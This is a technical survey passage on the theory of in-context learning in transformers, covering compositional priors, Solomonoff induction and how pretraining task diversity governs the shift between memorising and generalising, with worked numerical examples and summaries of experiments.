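*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the fixed collection of concepts in Xie's theory with a grammar that can generate new tasks. A probabilistic context-free grammar builds a tree, and a procedure called the yield turns the tree into text. The yield can pass a value such as "France" from one branch to another, look up a related value such as France's capital, and repeat a branch for different objects. A list of countries and capitals needs only a small tree, with a "repeat" node above an instruction to write a country and its capital.

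The description length $D[\tau]$ of a tree $\tau$ is its number of nodes. For some constant $\rho>0$, the prior probability of a tree is at least $e^{-\rho D[\tau]}$. Every tree the grammar permits therefore has a prior above zero, and each extra node divides this lower bound by $e^{\rho}$.

A small example shows how this helps with an unseen task:

> Australia → C
> Turkey → A
> Canada → O
> Switzerland →

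The rule is to give the first letter of the capital, so the next answer is "B", for Bern. Suppose the training text often names capitals and often gives the first letters of words, but never does both together. A prior over the tasks that occurred in training gives this rule a probability of zero. Now suppose instead that the prior covers combinations and gives each operation a probability of 1/50, so that the two together have a prior of 1/2,500. For simplicity, let all the remaining probability go to the explanation that the letters are arbitrary. That explanation gives each observed letter a probability of 1/26, while the rule gives it a probability of 1, so after $n$ demonstrations

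$$\frac{p(\text{rule}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{arbitrary}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{1}{2{,}499}\times 26^{\,n}$$

A rule with three operations, such as finding the capital, taking its first letter and giving the next letter of the alphabet, would have a prior probability of 1/125,000.

| Demonstrations | Posterior of a two-operation rule | Posterior of a three-operation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.000008 |
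| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.990 |

With 50 operations to choose from, each extra step multiplies the number of possible tasks by 50, and a model needs about 1.2 more demonstrations to make up for this. A model that learned every combination separately would have to learn 125,000 three-step tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes this argument in general form and also shows that if a learner ignores how a task is composed, its error bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

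Hahn and Goyal's first theorem concerns an ideal predictor that knows the distribution of documents exactly. Take a prompt for a function $\phi$ that grows one item at a time up to $n$ items, and count the predictor's wrong answers along the way. Averaged over the choice of inputs, the total is at most of the order of

$$R_n+D[\tau_\phi]$$

Here $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the description length of the function, and $R_n$, the iteration complexity, measures how much longer a description becomes when it applies an operation to $n$ objects instead of one. With a loop, $R_n$ can be as small as 1. In a plain context-free grammar it is infinite for any $n$ above 1, because such a grammar cannot keep the choice of operation the same across a list. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate goes to zero as the prompt gets longer.

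The result mainly assumes that such a grammar generated the text, that the grammar can express the task, and that repetition adds little complexity. The bound also omits constants that depend on the grammar, and it can be too loose to be informative when few objects are available for a prompt.

The theorem does not allow a predictor to choose a task with a prior probability of zero. It explains how the prior could include more tasks than any finite body of text contains. But it does not determine whether a network trained on such text would learn the grammar or only the combinations that occurred in the text.

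A second theorem concerns chain-of-thought prompts, which show an intermediate step before the answer. In the capitals example, the first line would become "Australia → Canberra → C". When a task applies one function and then another, showing the intermediate step gives a bound on the error at each step that involves the description length of only one of the functions. This bound is an average over all possible choices of the other function. If the intermediate step comes after the answer, the model still has to do the whole task at once, and the advantage disappears.

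### Experiments on recombination

To test the theory, Hahn and Goyal created artificial worlds, typically with 30 objects and ten random functions from objects to objects. They generated 500 million tokens of text about each world in several ways and trained transformers with 14 to 85 million weights. The compositional text came from short random programs containing loops, conditions and instructions to find a related object.

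Networks trained on compositional text were almost perfect on simple tasks and above chance on every group of tasks, including classification. Networks trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, as in GINC, could not do the test tasks, and those trained on ready-made prompts learned only to apply a single function. When the researchers removed loops from the programs, in-context learning disappeared, as the theorem predicts, but removing conditions did no visible harm.

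They also never put two of the functions in the same program. The training distribution therefore gave any combination of the two a probability of zero, so the theorem does not cover this test. On tasks defined by logical conditions on the objects in the prompt, the networks still did nearly as well with this pair as with others, and accuracy fell significantly only on some of the most complex tasks. This is good evidence that the networks' inductive bias let them generalize beyond the combinations in their training distribution.

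However, even the largest network failed when it had to apply one of these two functions to the result of the other and give only the final answer. The smallest network succeeded if the prompt showed the intermediate object first. The networks could therefore reuse both functions, but they could chain them only when the intermediate result was written out.

Hahn and Goyal then examined a three-layer network with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probe could identify which functions related the three most recent tokens, most accurately from the second layer. In the third layer, some components mainly used information from earlier positions with the same role in the document. Forcing the third layer to use only such positions improved the network's predictions, while doing the same in other layers made them worse. The probe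 alone shows only that the information is present, but together with the intervention it suggests that the network works out a document's structure and then uses it to find relevant earlier examples.

Unlike natural language, the artificial documents repeat a lot of structure within a document but share no vocabulary or grammar across documents. A smaller test on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, used ten-letter strings and operations such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last letters. Composing operations was again difficult, and intermediate steps helped more when they came before the answer. There are more than $10^{14}$ such strings, so the model had probably not seen the particular inputs, but it may well have seen the operations.

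Combinations of the same number of operations can differ in difficulty. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tests a network on puzzles that require it to transform a small pattern and move it to a marked position. The network solved all 72 tasks that combined a rotation with a move, but only 47 of the 72 that combined a reflection with a move. A theory based on description length could fit this result if reflection takes longer to describe in terms of the operations the network has learned, but that length would have to be measured independently of the network's results.

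### Unfamiliar instructions and familiar steps

An instruction can be new even when the task is familiar. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the example of an Indian English speaker who uses "revert" to mean "reply", when a model has mostly seen it mean "undo" in code. They call an instruction unsupported if it never appears with the intended task in the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the intended task then has zero probability given the instruction, even though its prior probability is positive.

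To get around this, they begin with a familiar instruction and follow a continuous path to the unfamiliar one through the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They assume that the evidence an instruction provides for each rival task changes smoothly along this path and remains finite at the end. In outline, the error after $N$ demonstrations is then at most of the order of

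$$\exp\big(-\alpha N+L\,d\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the evidence each demonstration provides for the right task, $d$ is the distance between the two instructions, and $L$ is the greatest rate at which the evidence from the instruction can change along the path. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the instruction costs 6 units, the demonstrations cancel out that cost after 12 examples, and the error bound then continues to fall. Repeating the same odd instruction beside every demonstration adds no further cost. But if each demonstration carries a different odd instruction that costs another 0.6 units, the cost grows faster than the evidence and extra examples need not help.

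The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the path. The training distribution does not determine the evidence from an instruction that never appears with the task in training, so the finite value at the end of the path comes from the assumption, not from Bayes' rule. The bound for a real model also includes a separate term for how far the model departs from this extended predictor.

To test the general pattern, they gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, between one and 50 solved addition problems in which the answers were always sums but the operator could be wrong. When every problem used "×", each additional problem had gradually less effect on the probability of the correct answer. When the wrong operator varied, the probability kept jumping even after many problems. This fits the prediction, but all the prompts ended in the same query.

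A separate test varied how much evidence the demonstrations provided. For example, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "give the capital" and "give the largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. In a task that matched countries with sports, the same Qwen3 model reached 60.2% accuracy with eight demonstrations that pointed clearly to one rule and 20.2% with eight ambiguous ones.

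If the task itself is missing from the prior, Tong and colleagues suggest dividing it into $K$ steps that are each familiar. The model then never has to select the complete task. With $N$ demonstrations of every step, the total error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\Big]$$

The first term measures how hard it is to identify step $k$ from its demonstrations, and $\varepsilon_k$ measures how far the trained model departs from the ideal predictor on that step. More demonstrations reduce only the first term, so a single step that the model does badly can make the whole plan fail. The theorem also assumes that someone has supplied the plan. The theory does not address how to find the right steps, which may be the hardest part of a new task.

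They tested this on Llama3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan used six-digit addition and other operations they had trained the model on. Another included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and it did worse than asking for the answer directly. The researchers chose both plans and trained the model on the steps of the first, so the experiment shows that familiar steps matter, but not that a model can find them.

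### A preference for simple rules

Solomonoff induction removes the gap by making the prior as wide as possible. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions for what comes next. In the simplest version, a program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long gets weight $2^{-|p|}$, so the probability of a sequence $x$ is

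$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ on a fixed universal computer. Suppose a 12-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 five times and then only zeros. After 0101010101 both programs fit, but the first has $2^8=256$ times the weight, so the prediction strongly favours another 01. If zeros follow instead, the first program drops out and the second takes over. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) describes this as a mixture of explanations whose weights change by Bayes' rule, and applies it to prompts outside the training distribution.

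Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the data, the method's total prediction error over an infinite sequence is finite. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) notes that the predictions therefore become accurate, but the learner may not identify the process that produced the data. The method is impossible to carry out exactly, because no program can compute $m(x)$ for every sequence.

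*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that using the model approximates his method of prediction. If so, a model could in principle infer almost any rule from a long enough prompt. Wan and Mei support the claim by showing that a model classifies text better when the examples in its prompt are ones it was unsure about. But many other theories of learning would also predict that difficult examples are useful, so this result is weak evidence that models approximate Solomonoff induction.

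In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object that training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and that the loss does not weight rules by program length. They add that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's. This is a convincing objection to the proof, but trained models may still prefer simple rules for some other reason.

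Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on Markov chains and linear regressions in which a more complex type of model could always reproduce the data from a simpler type. The transformers consistently chose the simplest type that could account for the data. GPT-4 showed a similar tendency on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output.

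This preference does not require a prior over programs, however. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and another is that its bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A particular sequence of 16 tosses with eight heads has a probability of 1/65,536 under the first hypothesis and 1/218,790 under the second. The sequence favours the first by a factor of 3.3, even though the second includes the fair coin, because the second spreads its probability over many biases that fit badly. Any Bayesian predictor trained on both kinds of coin would show this preference. Deora and colleagues explain their results in the same way, so the results support Bayesian inference over the training tasks at least as much as Solomonoff induction.

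Zenil and colleagues tested the comparison more directly, on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted sequences of digits produced by 177,591 small programs. The test relies on the fact that if a mixture gives weight $w$ to one predictor, its total loss can exceed that predictor's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. They chose a simple predictor that counts how often each digit has occurred. With a weight of 0.10, the limit is 3.32 bits.

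No model stayed within this limit. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple predictor, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three closest models and kept growing for the others. The weight of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, and a mixture that gave the simple predictor a weight of about 1/8,000 could fall 13 bits behind, so the three closest models could still be mixtures of some kind. The growing gaps of the others are harder to reconcile with Solomonoff induction. However, the test used compressed copies of the models, some with as few as 1.9 bits per parameter, and compression may have made their predictions worse.

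Also, no single measure of simplicity always predicts which solution a network will learn in training. *ALTA* (2024) introduces a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. On one task that both a 7-rule and a 31-rule program could do, trained transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needed fewer layers. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies whether networks learn word-order or hierarchical rules for English grammar, and attributes the preference for either to the training data. Ahuja and colleagues had argued that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler, but this does not explain why networks learn it later than the word-order rule, or why some training runs never settle on it.

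The evidence favours a weaker claim than Wan and Mei's. Models are often biased towards simpler explanations, but what counts as simple depends on their design and training data, and no good evidence shows that their prior extends to every computable rule.

### Which training tasks help with unusual ones

If the prior comes from the training data, then the choice of training tasks should affect how well a model handles unusual ones. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* studies this choice mathematically. Let $\pi(\theta^*)$ be the prior density of the true task and $T$ the number of examples in the prompt. For an ideal predictor, the error in identifying the task is at most

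$$\frac{C}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}+O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

for a constant $C$. A rare task therefore takes longer to identify. A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme tasks more probability than a bell curve does, which reduces this cost. For a task at distance 10 from the centre, measured in units of the distribution's scale, the main term grows like 100 under a bell curve but only like $4\log 10\approx 9.2$ under a heavy-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom.

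Heavy tails are a disadvantage when the training set contains a limited number of tasks, $N$, because a small sample represents extreme tasks poorly, although those tasks are informative. The upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training tasks and its error on new ones shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but it is larger for heavy tails. For the bound to hold in all but one case in a million, it can include a factor of 1,000 if the task distribution has only two finite moments, and about 4 if it has ten.

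Experiments with linear regression followed the predicted pattern. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, models trained on tasks drawn from a bell curve did best on ordinary test tasks, while models trained on tasks drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution did best on tasks far from the centre. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost that advantage. The result on identifying tasks assumes an ideal predictor. The result on limited data assumes, among other things, that a small change in the prompt cannot change the model's answer much. All the experiments used numerical tasks.

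Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact error formula for a simpler case. Each task is a list of coefficients for a linear regression, and the model is a stripped-down transformer with linear attention. The matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ describe how much the tasks vary in each direction during training and testing. The error is the sum of a part that does not depend on how those directions line up and a misalignment part,

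$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $\mathcal K$ is a matrix that depends on the training data. $\mathcal K$ gives a low penalty to directions in which the training tasks varied a lot and a high penalty to directions in which they varied little. With two directions and penalties of 0.2 and 1.0, test tasks that vary only in the first direction, by 2 units, have a misalignment error of 0.2. If they vary by 1 unit in each direction the error is 0.6, and if all the variation is in the second direction it is 1.0.

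In this model, adding more distinct training tasks reduces the error when training and test tasks are well aligned, but can increase it when they are not. When there are few distinct tasks, concentrating them in the most important directions can work better than matching the test distribution, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration increases the error again.

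The formula is exact only for linear attention with normally distributed inputs and tasks, in the limit where the number of coefficients and the amount of data are both very large. Letey and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on linear regression, and their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with its errors. A much simpler measure, which multiplies $C_{\text{test}}$ by the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$, reached 0.96. Most of the information needed to predict which test tasks would be difficult was therefore in how much the training tasks varied in the same directions as the test tasks.

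## Training small models on known tasks: when they memorise and when they learn the general rule

A researcher who trains a small network from scratch on artificial tasks knows which test tasks are new. If the tasks are simple, the researcher can also calculate an ideal Bayesian predictor's answer to each prompt and compare it with the network's. GINC had only five training concepts, but later experiments have ranged from one training task to more than a million.

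### Two ideal predictors for one set of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. In their main experiment, a task is a list of eight coefficients, $w$. A demonstration pairs eight random inputs, $x$, with the output $y=w^\top x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. A prompt contains up to 16 demonstrations of one task.

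Before training, the researchers drew $M$ tasks from a standard normal distribution, where $M$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so even a network trained on two tasks never saw the same sequence twice.

The memorising predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the $M$ training tasks, all equally probable. It estimates the coefficients by averaging the training tasks $w_i$, with more weight on those that fit the demonstrations:

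$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_l^\top x_j)^2\Big)}\;w_i$$

The generalising predictor has a prior that covers the whole normal distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks. Its estimate is ridge regression, now for several coefficients at once:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

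Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $y$ is the list of their outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose a task has a single coefficient, the training tasks are the slopes −1 and +1, and a prompt contains the pair (1, 2) three times, which suggests a slope near 2. The squared errors sum to 3 for +1 and 27 for −1. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ gives exponents of −6 and −54, so +1 gets $e^{48}$ times as much weight as −1, and the memorising estimate is 1.00. Ridge regression gives $6/(3+0.25)=1.85$.

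| Demonstrations of (1, 2) | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

More demonstrations bring ridge regression closer to 2, but the memorising predictor can never go above 1. But on the training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore behave like the memorising predictor for any finite $M$, and would do badly on new tasks unless $M$ was enormous.

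### How many tasks it takes

Networks trained on up to about $2^6=64$ tasks closely matched the memorising predictor. Their error was nearly the lowest possible on training tasks, but much larger than ridge regression's on new ones. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions came closer to those of ridge regression. These networks did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but their training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

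Raventós and colleagues kept the number of training tasks, $M$, fixed and increased the number of training sequences. When $M$ was below a threshold, the extra training moved the network's answers away from ridge regression, as expected if the network was becoming more specialised in its training tasks. Above the threshold, it brought the answers closer to ridge regression. The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

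The threshold of roughly $2^{14}$ tasks is small for eight dimensions, since a grid with only four values for each coefficient would have $4^8=65{,}536$ points. The memorising predictor is still much worse than ridge regression at this threshold, so the network's success cannot be due to the training tasks filling the space. The threshold also rose slowly with the number of coefficients, to roughly $2^{15}$ at 16 and $2^{16}$ at 32, whereas the number of points in such a grid grows exponentially.

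The researchers checked whether the network had memorised the training tasks imprecisely, which could produce something like a continuous prior. They replaced each training task in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With $2^5$ training tasks, it did no better than the memorising predictor, but with $2^{15}$ it did as well as ridge regression.

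Whether a network generalised depended not only on task diversity but also on its size and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also made the predictions worse.

The test tasks, which Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new", came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. The experiment therefore shows inference beyond the tasks seen in training, but only within one family of tasks. The networks learned the distribution of tasks from the data. When the researchers drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution instead.

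### What "non-Bayesian" means here

The paper's title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian", by which Raventós and colleagues mean that the network is not Bayesian with respect to the $M$ training tasks. Ridge regression is still exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a normal prior over the coefficients, so the network acts like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers more than those $M$ tasks.

The result therefore contradicts Xie and colleagues' assumption that a model takes its prior from the training distribution. That distribution gave every new task in this experiment zero probability, but the networks solved them anyway, so their prior also covered tasks outside that distribution.

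Almost any behaviour can be described as Bayesian if the prior is chosen after seeing the behaviour. The description is testable here because the researchers fixed the wider distribution before training and could calculate its predictions. Nobody has written down the corresponding distribution for a language model.

### Why an imperfect fit can give the general rule

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The example with two slopes illustrates the idea. For the training slopes −1 and +1, the memorising formula simplifies to

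$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i y_i\Big)$$

which is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Suppose a learner cannot yet represent this curve and can only form a weighted sum of the outputs $y_i$. For given inputs, the weighted sum with the lowest average error depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. The slopes −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard normal distribution, so the best weighted sum is

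$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is ridge regression. The learner has been trained to fit only two tasks, yet it outputs 1.85 for the prompt with three copies of (1, 2). If it later learns to produce the S-shaped curve, its training loss falls and its output for that prompt drops to 1.00.

Turnbull and Simon prove a related result, with some approximations, for kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features of the prompt. These models learn simple polynomial terms before complicated ones. They first predict from the average training task, then learn a degree-three term that approximates ridge regression when the prompt is long. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks, such as skewness and tail heaviness, and pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. A normal distribution has no such details, so these terms help only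 with memorising.

Their theory predicts that a network can learn the general rule from very few tasks if the tasks have the right mean and variances. To test this, they trained a network with fixed random features on just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. With 96 demonstrations in the prompt, the network solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not begun to memorise after a billion training samples.

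The more important test used ordinary 12-layer transformers, which can develop their own features. All were trained on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The sets of tasks differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which measure how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. With an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. Shrinking the fourth-order statistics to 0.3 times their original size delayed memorisation. With those statistics removed, the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

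This is good evidence that the number of tasks matters partly because a larger random sample looks more like the distribution it came from. Raventós and colleagues had doubted that their threshold was just due to underfitting, because training their smaller network four times as long did not move it. Both findings can hold if the details a network needs for memorising are so faint in a large set of tasks that learning them takes much longer than anyone trained. But the Laplace result shows that networks can also learn real features of a family beyond its mean and variance. Turnbull and Simon's analysis covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

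Learners that develop features may gain more from varied training tasks than kernel learners do. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares the two on a regression problem. Training on more tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new tasks for both, but the kernel learner became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

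### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for the same pair of predictors in three settings.

| Setting | The prompt | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Colours of balls drawn from one urn | Averages the urns from training, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts the colours in the prompt and adds one to each count |
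| Linear regression | Inputs with their outputs | Averages the training tasks in the same way | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then an item to label | Uses the stored labels of similar items from training and ignores the prompt | Uses the labels of similar items in the prompt |

Suppose training included two urns, with 30% and 70% red balls, and nine of the ten balls in a prompt are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the second urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.70. With two colours, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of $(9+1)/(10+2)=0.83$.

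In all three settings, transformers behaved mostly like one predictor or the other, depending on the number of training tasks and the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain which one dominates by treating pretraining itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage accumulates as training goes on. But it has to store every task, so it is more complex, and the theory assumes that networks have a prior preference for simple solutions. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

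$$\eta(N,M)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}\big)-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

$L$ is a predictor's average loss on the training data and $K$ is its complexity. Complexity as defined in Solomonoff's theory cannot be computed, so the researchers estimated $K$ by compressing each predictor's code and data with several programs and taking the smallest file size. The network's predicted output is a mixture that gives the memorising predictor a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and the generalising predictor the rest.

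Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are free parameters. They set how quickly the network learns from additional data, how strongly it penalises complexity and how much the difference in loss counts. For example, if $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, the memorising predictor's loss is lower by 0.1 and the penalty for its extra complexity is 10 units, then $\eta=0.1\sqrt N-10$. The memorising predictor's weight is then 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. If more tasks halve its advantage in loss and double the complexity penalty, its weight reaches 50% after 160,000 steps instead of 10,000. A modest increase in diversity can therefore delay memorising for so long that it seems to have been prevented permanently.

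Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to a network's outputs under some training conditions, then predicted its outputs under others without looking at its weights. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network size and prompt format, each with 11 training runs. On average, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in linear regression, agreed with the network at a rate of 0.92 in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with its outputs for balls and urns. Removing any of the three numbers made the fit worse.

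Few theories of in-context learning make predictions this precise, but the researchers supplied both predictors in advance. They tested the fit on prompts drawn from the training tasks and left new tasks for later work. Their measure of complexity also failed for three classification conditions, where they multiplied the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. The theory also assumes a preference for simplicity. The accurate fit supports this assumption but does not explain how training produces the preference.

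Wider networks memorised more and had a lower complexity penalty in the fitted model. Raventós and colleagues likewise found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small network. In these experiments, greater capacity made the training tasks easier to store and did not by itself favour the general rule.

### General solutions that fade

In both accounts, a network can learn a general solution and later lose it. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Singh and colleagues with naming this effect in 2023, when they called in-context learning "transient". In a classification task, a transformer first learned to copy labels from the prompt, but after enough training it relied on item-label pairs stored in its weights.

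*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the effect and found that in-context learning and the strategy that replaced it coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the balance gradually shifting towards the second. The second strategy still used the prompt to identify which labels were available, but matched items to labels from memory. A network can therefore keep using its context after it stops learning the task from that context.

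The effect occurs only when a network can memorise the tasks. In one experiment in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every training prompt had its own random rule for assigning labels, and the roughly 410 million rules were too many to store. When the network could also solve the training task from memory, accuracy on prompts that required the context rose early and then slowly declined.

Networks do not always learn the general solution before they memorise. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks classifying handwritten characters first used the context and later relied on information stored in their weights. Networks fitting sine curves relied on stored information first and began to use the context only late in training. Some general solutions may be harder to learn than a stored approximation.

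Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied how memorising and generalising compete in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorise by identifying which training chain produced a sequence and recalling that chain's transition probabilities. It can generalise by counting the transitions in the sequence itself.

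Below about 94 chains, the networks memorised. Between that number and a second threshold, estimated at 7,000, they suddenly learned to count transitions but went back to memorising with more training. The general solution lasted for a time that grew roughly as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it should last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Beyond 7,000, the researchers expect it to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably. That is an extrapolation, although a separate estimate from the share of chains memorised agrees with it.

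The lower threshold depends on which solution develops faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general solution without changing the network's design, and rose tenfold when they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain. They also trained 64 networks with different random starting points on the same distribution of 94 chains. Some soon learned the general solution and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps, so the training distribution alone is not enough to predict how a network near this threshold will generalise.

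Researchers still disagree about whether the general solution is permanent when there are enough tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, networks kept getting closer to ridge regression for as long as they were trained. In a mathematical model from *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks also falls steadily during training when there are many training tasks, but rises when there are few. Wurgaft and colleagues say they refute Raventós and colleagues' claim, because in their own networks the relative distance kept moving towards the memorising predictor.

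The disagreement is partly about measurement. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and a network is 0.30 from the generalising predictor and 0.90 from the memorising one. If further training reduces these distances to 0.25 and 0.80, the network has moved closer to both. But it has moved further towards the memorising predictor, so its relative distance rises from 0.20 to 0.225, on a scale where 1 means pure memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks, in a set-up with less noise and longer prompts, and confirmed that the absolute distance to ridge regression, the generalising predictor, was still falling. The measurements of Raventós and colleagues therefore stand, and it remains unknown whether much longer training would eventually reverse the trend.

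### Data that favour learning from context

In 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues examined properties of the training data other than the number of tasks. According to a summary by Raventós and colleagues, in-context learning emerged in an artificial setting only if the data were bursty and included rare classes. In bursty data, an item that occurs once tends to occur again soon afterwards. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, a character's name may appear often in one book but in almost no others.

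Burstiness should matter because it makes the examples in a prompt useful more often. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common classes and each training prompt contains eight labelled examples, chosen independently. The class that the network has to label then appears among the examples in only about 0.08% of prompts, so training does little to make the network use the examples. If the data are bursty and the class usually appears two or three times in the prompt, copying its label is a good strategy from the start.

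Storing labels in the weights works less well when classes are rare. A network can store the label of a class that appears thousands of times in its training data, but it has little chance to learn one that appears only twice. If many rare classes together make up a substantial share of the data, a network that relies on its weights will keep making errors on them, and learning from context can reduce those errors. This fits the trade-off described by Wurgaft and colleagues, since storing a rare class adds complexity but reduces the average loss very little.

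### From toy tasks to language

Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them. Their threshold therefore has no direct equivalent for a language model. For example, a web corpus contains many examples of "name the capital of a country" if that is one task, but far fewer examples per task if every country is a separate one. The wider family of tasks is also unknown. Linear regression has one natural family, but the demonstrations in a language prompt could belong to several.

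Language models may also differ in how often they see each task. When trained on $2^{15}$ distinct tasks, the main network saw each one about 3,900 times, always in the same format. In text, some facts and exercises occur that often and others occur once. A language model might therefore memorise the common tasks and infer the rare ones from context, so there may be no single threshold for the whole model.

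*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, by Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, examines a similar question in small networks and language models, using items with two features. The prompt shows that items AX and AW have one label and that BW has another, and the model must then label BX. A learner that uses the simplest rule looks only at the first feature and gives BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole items chooses each label half the time, because BX is equally similar to AX and BW.

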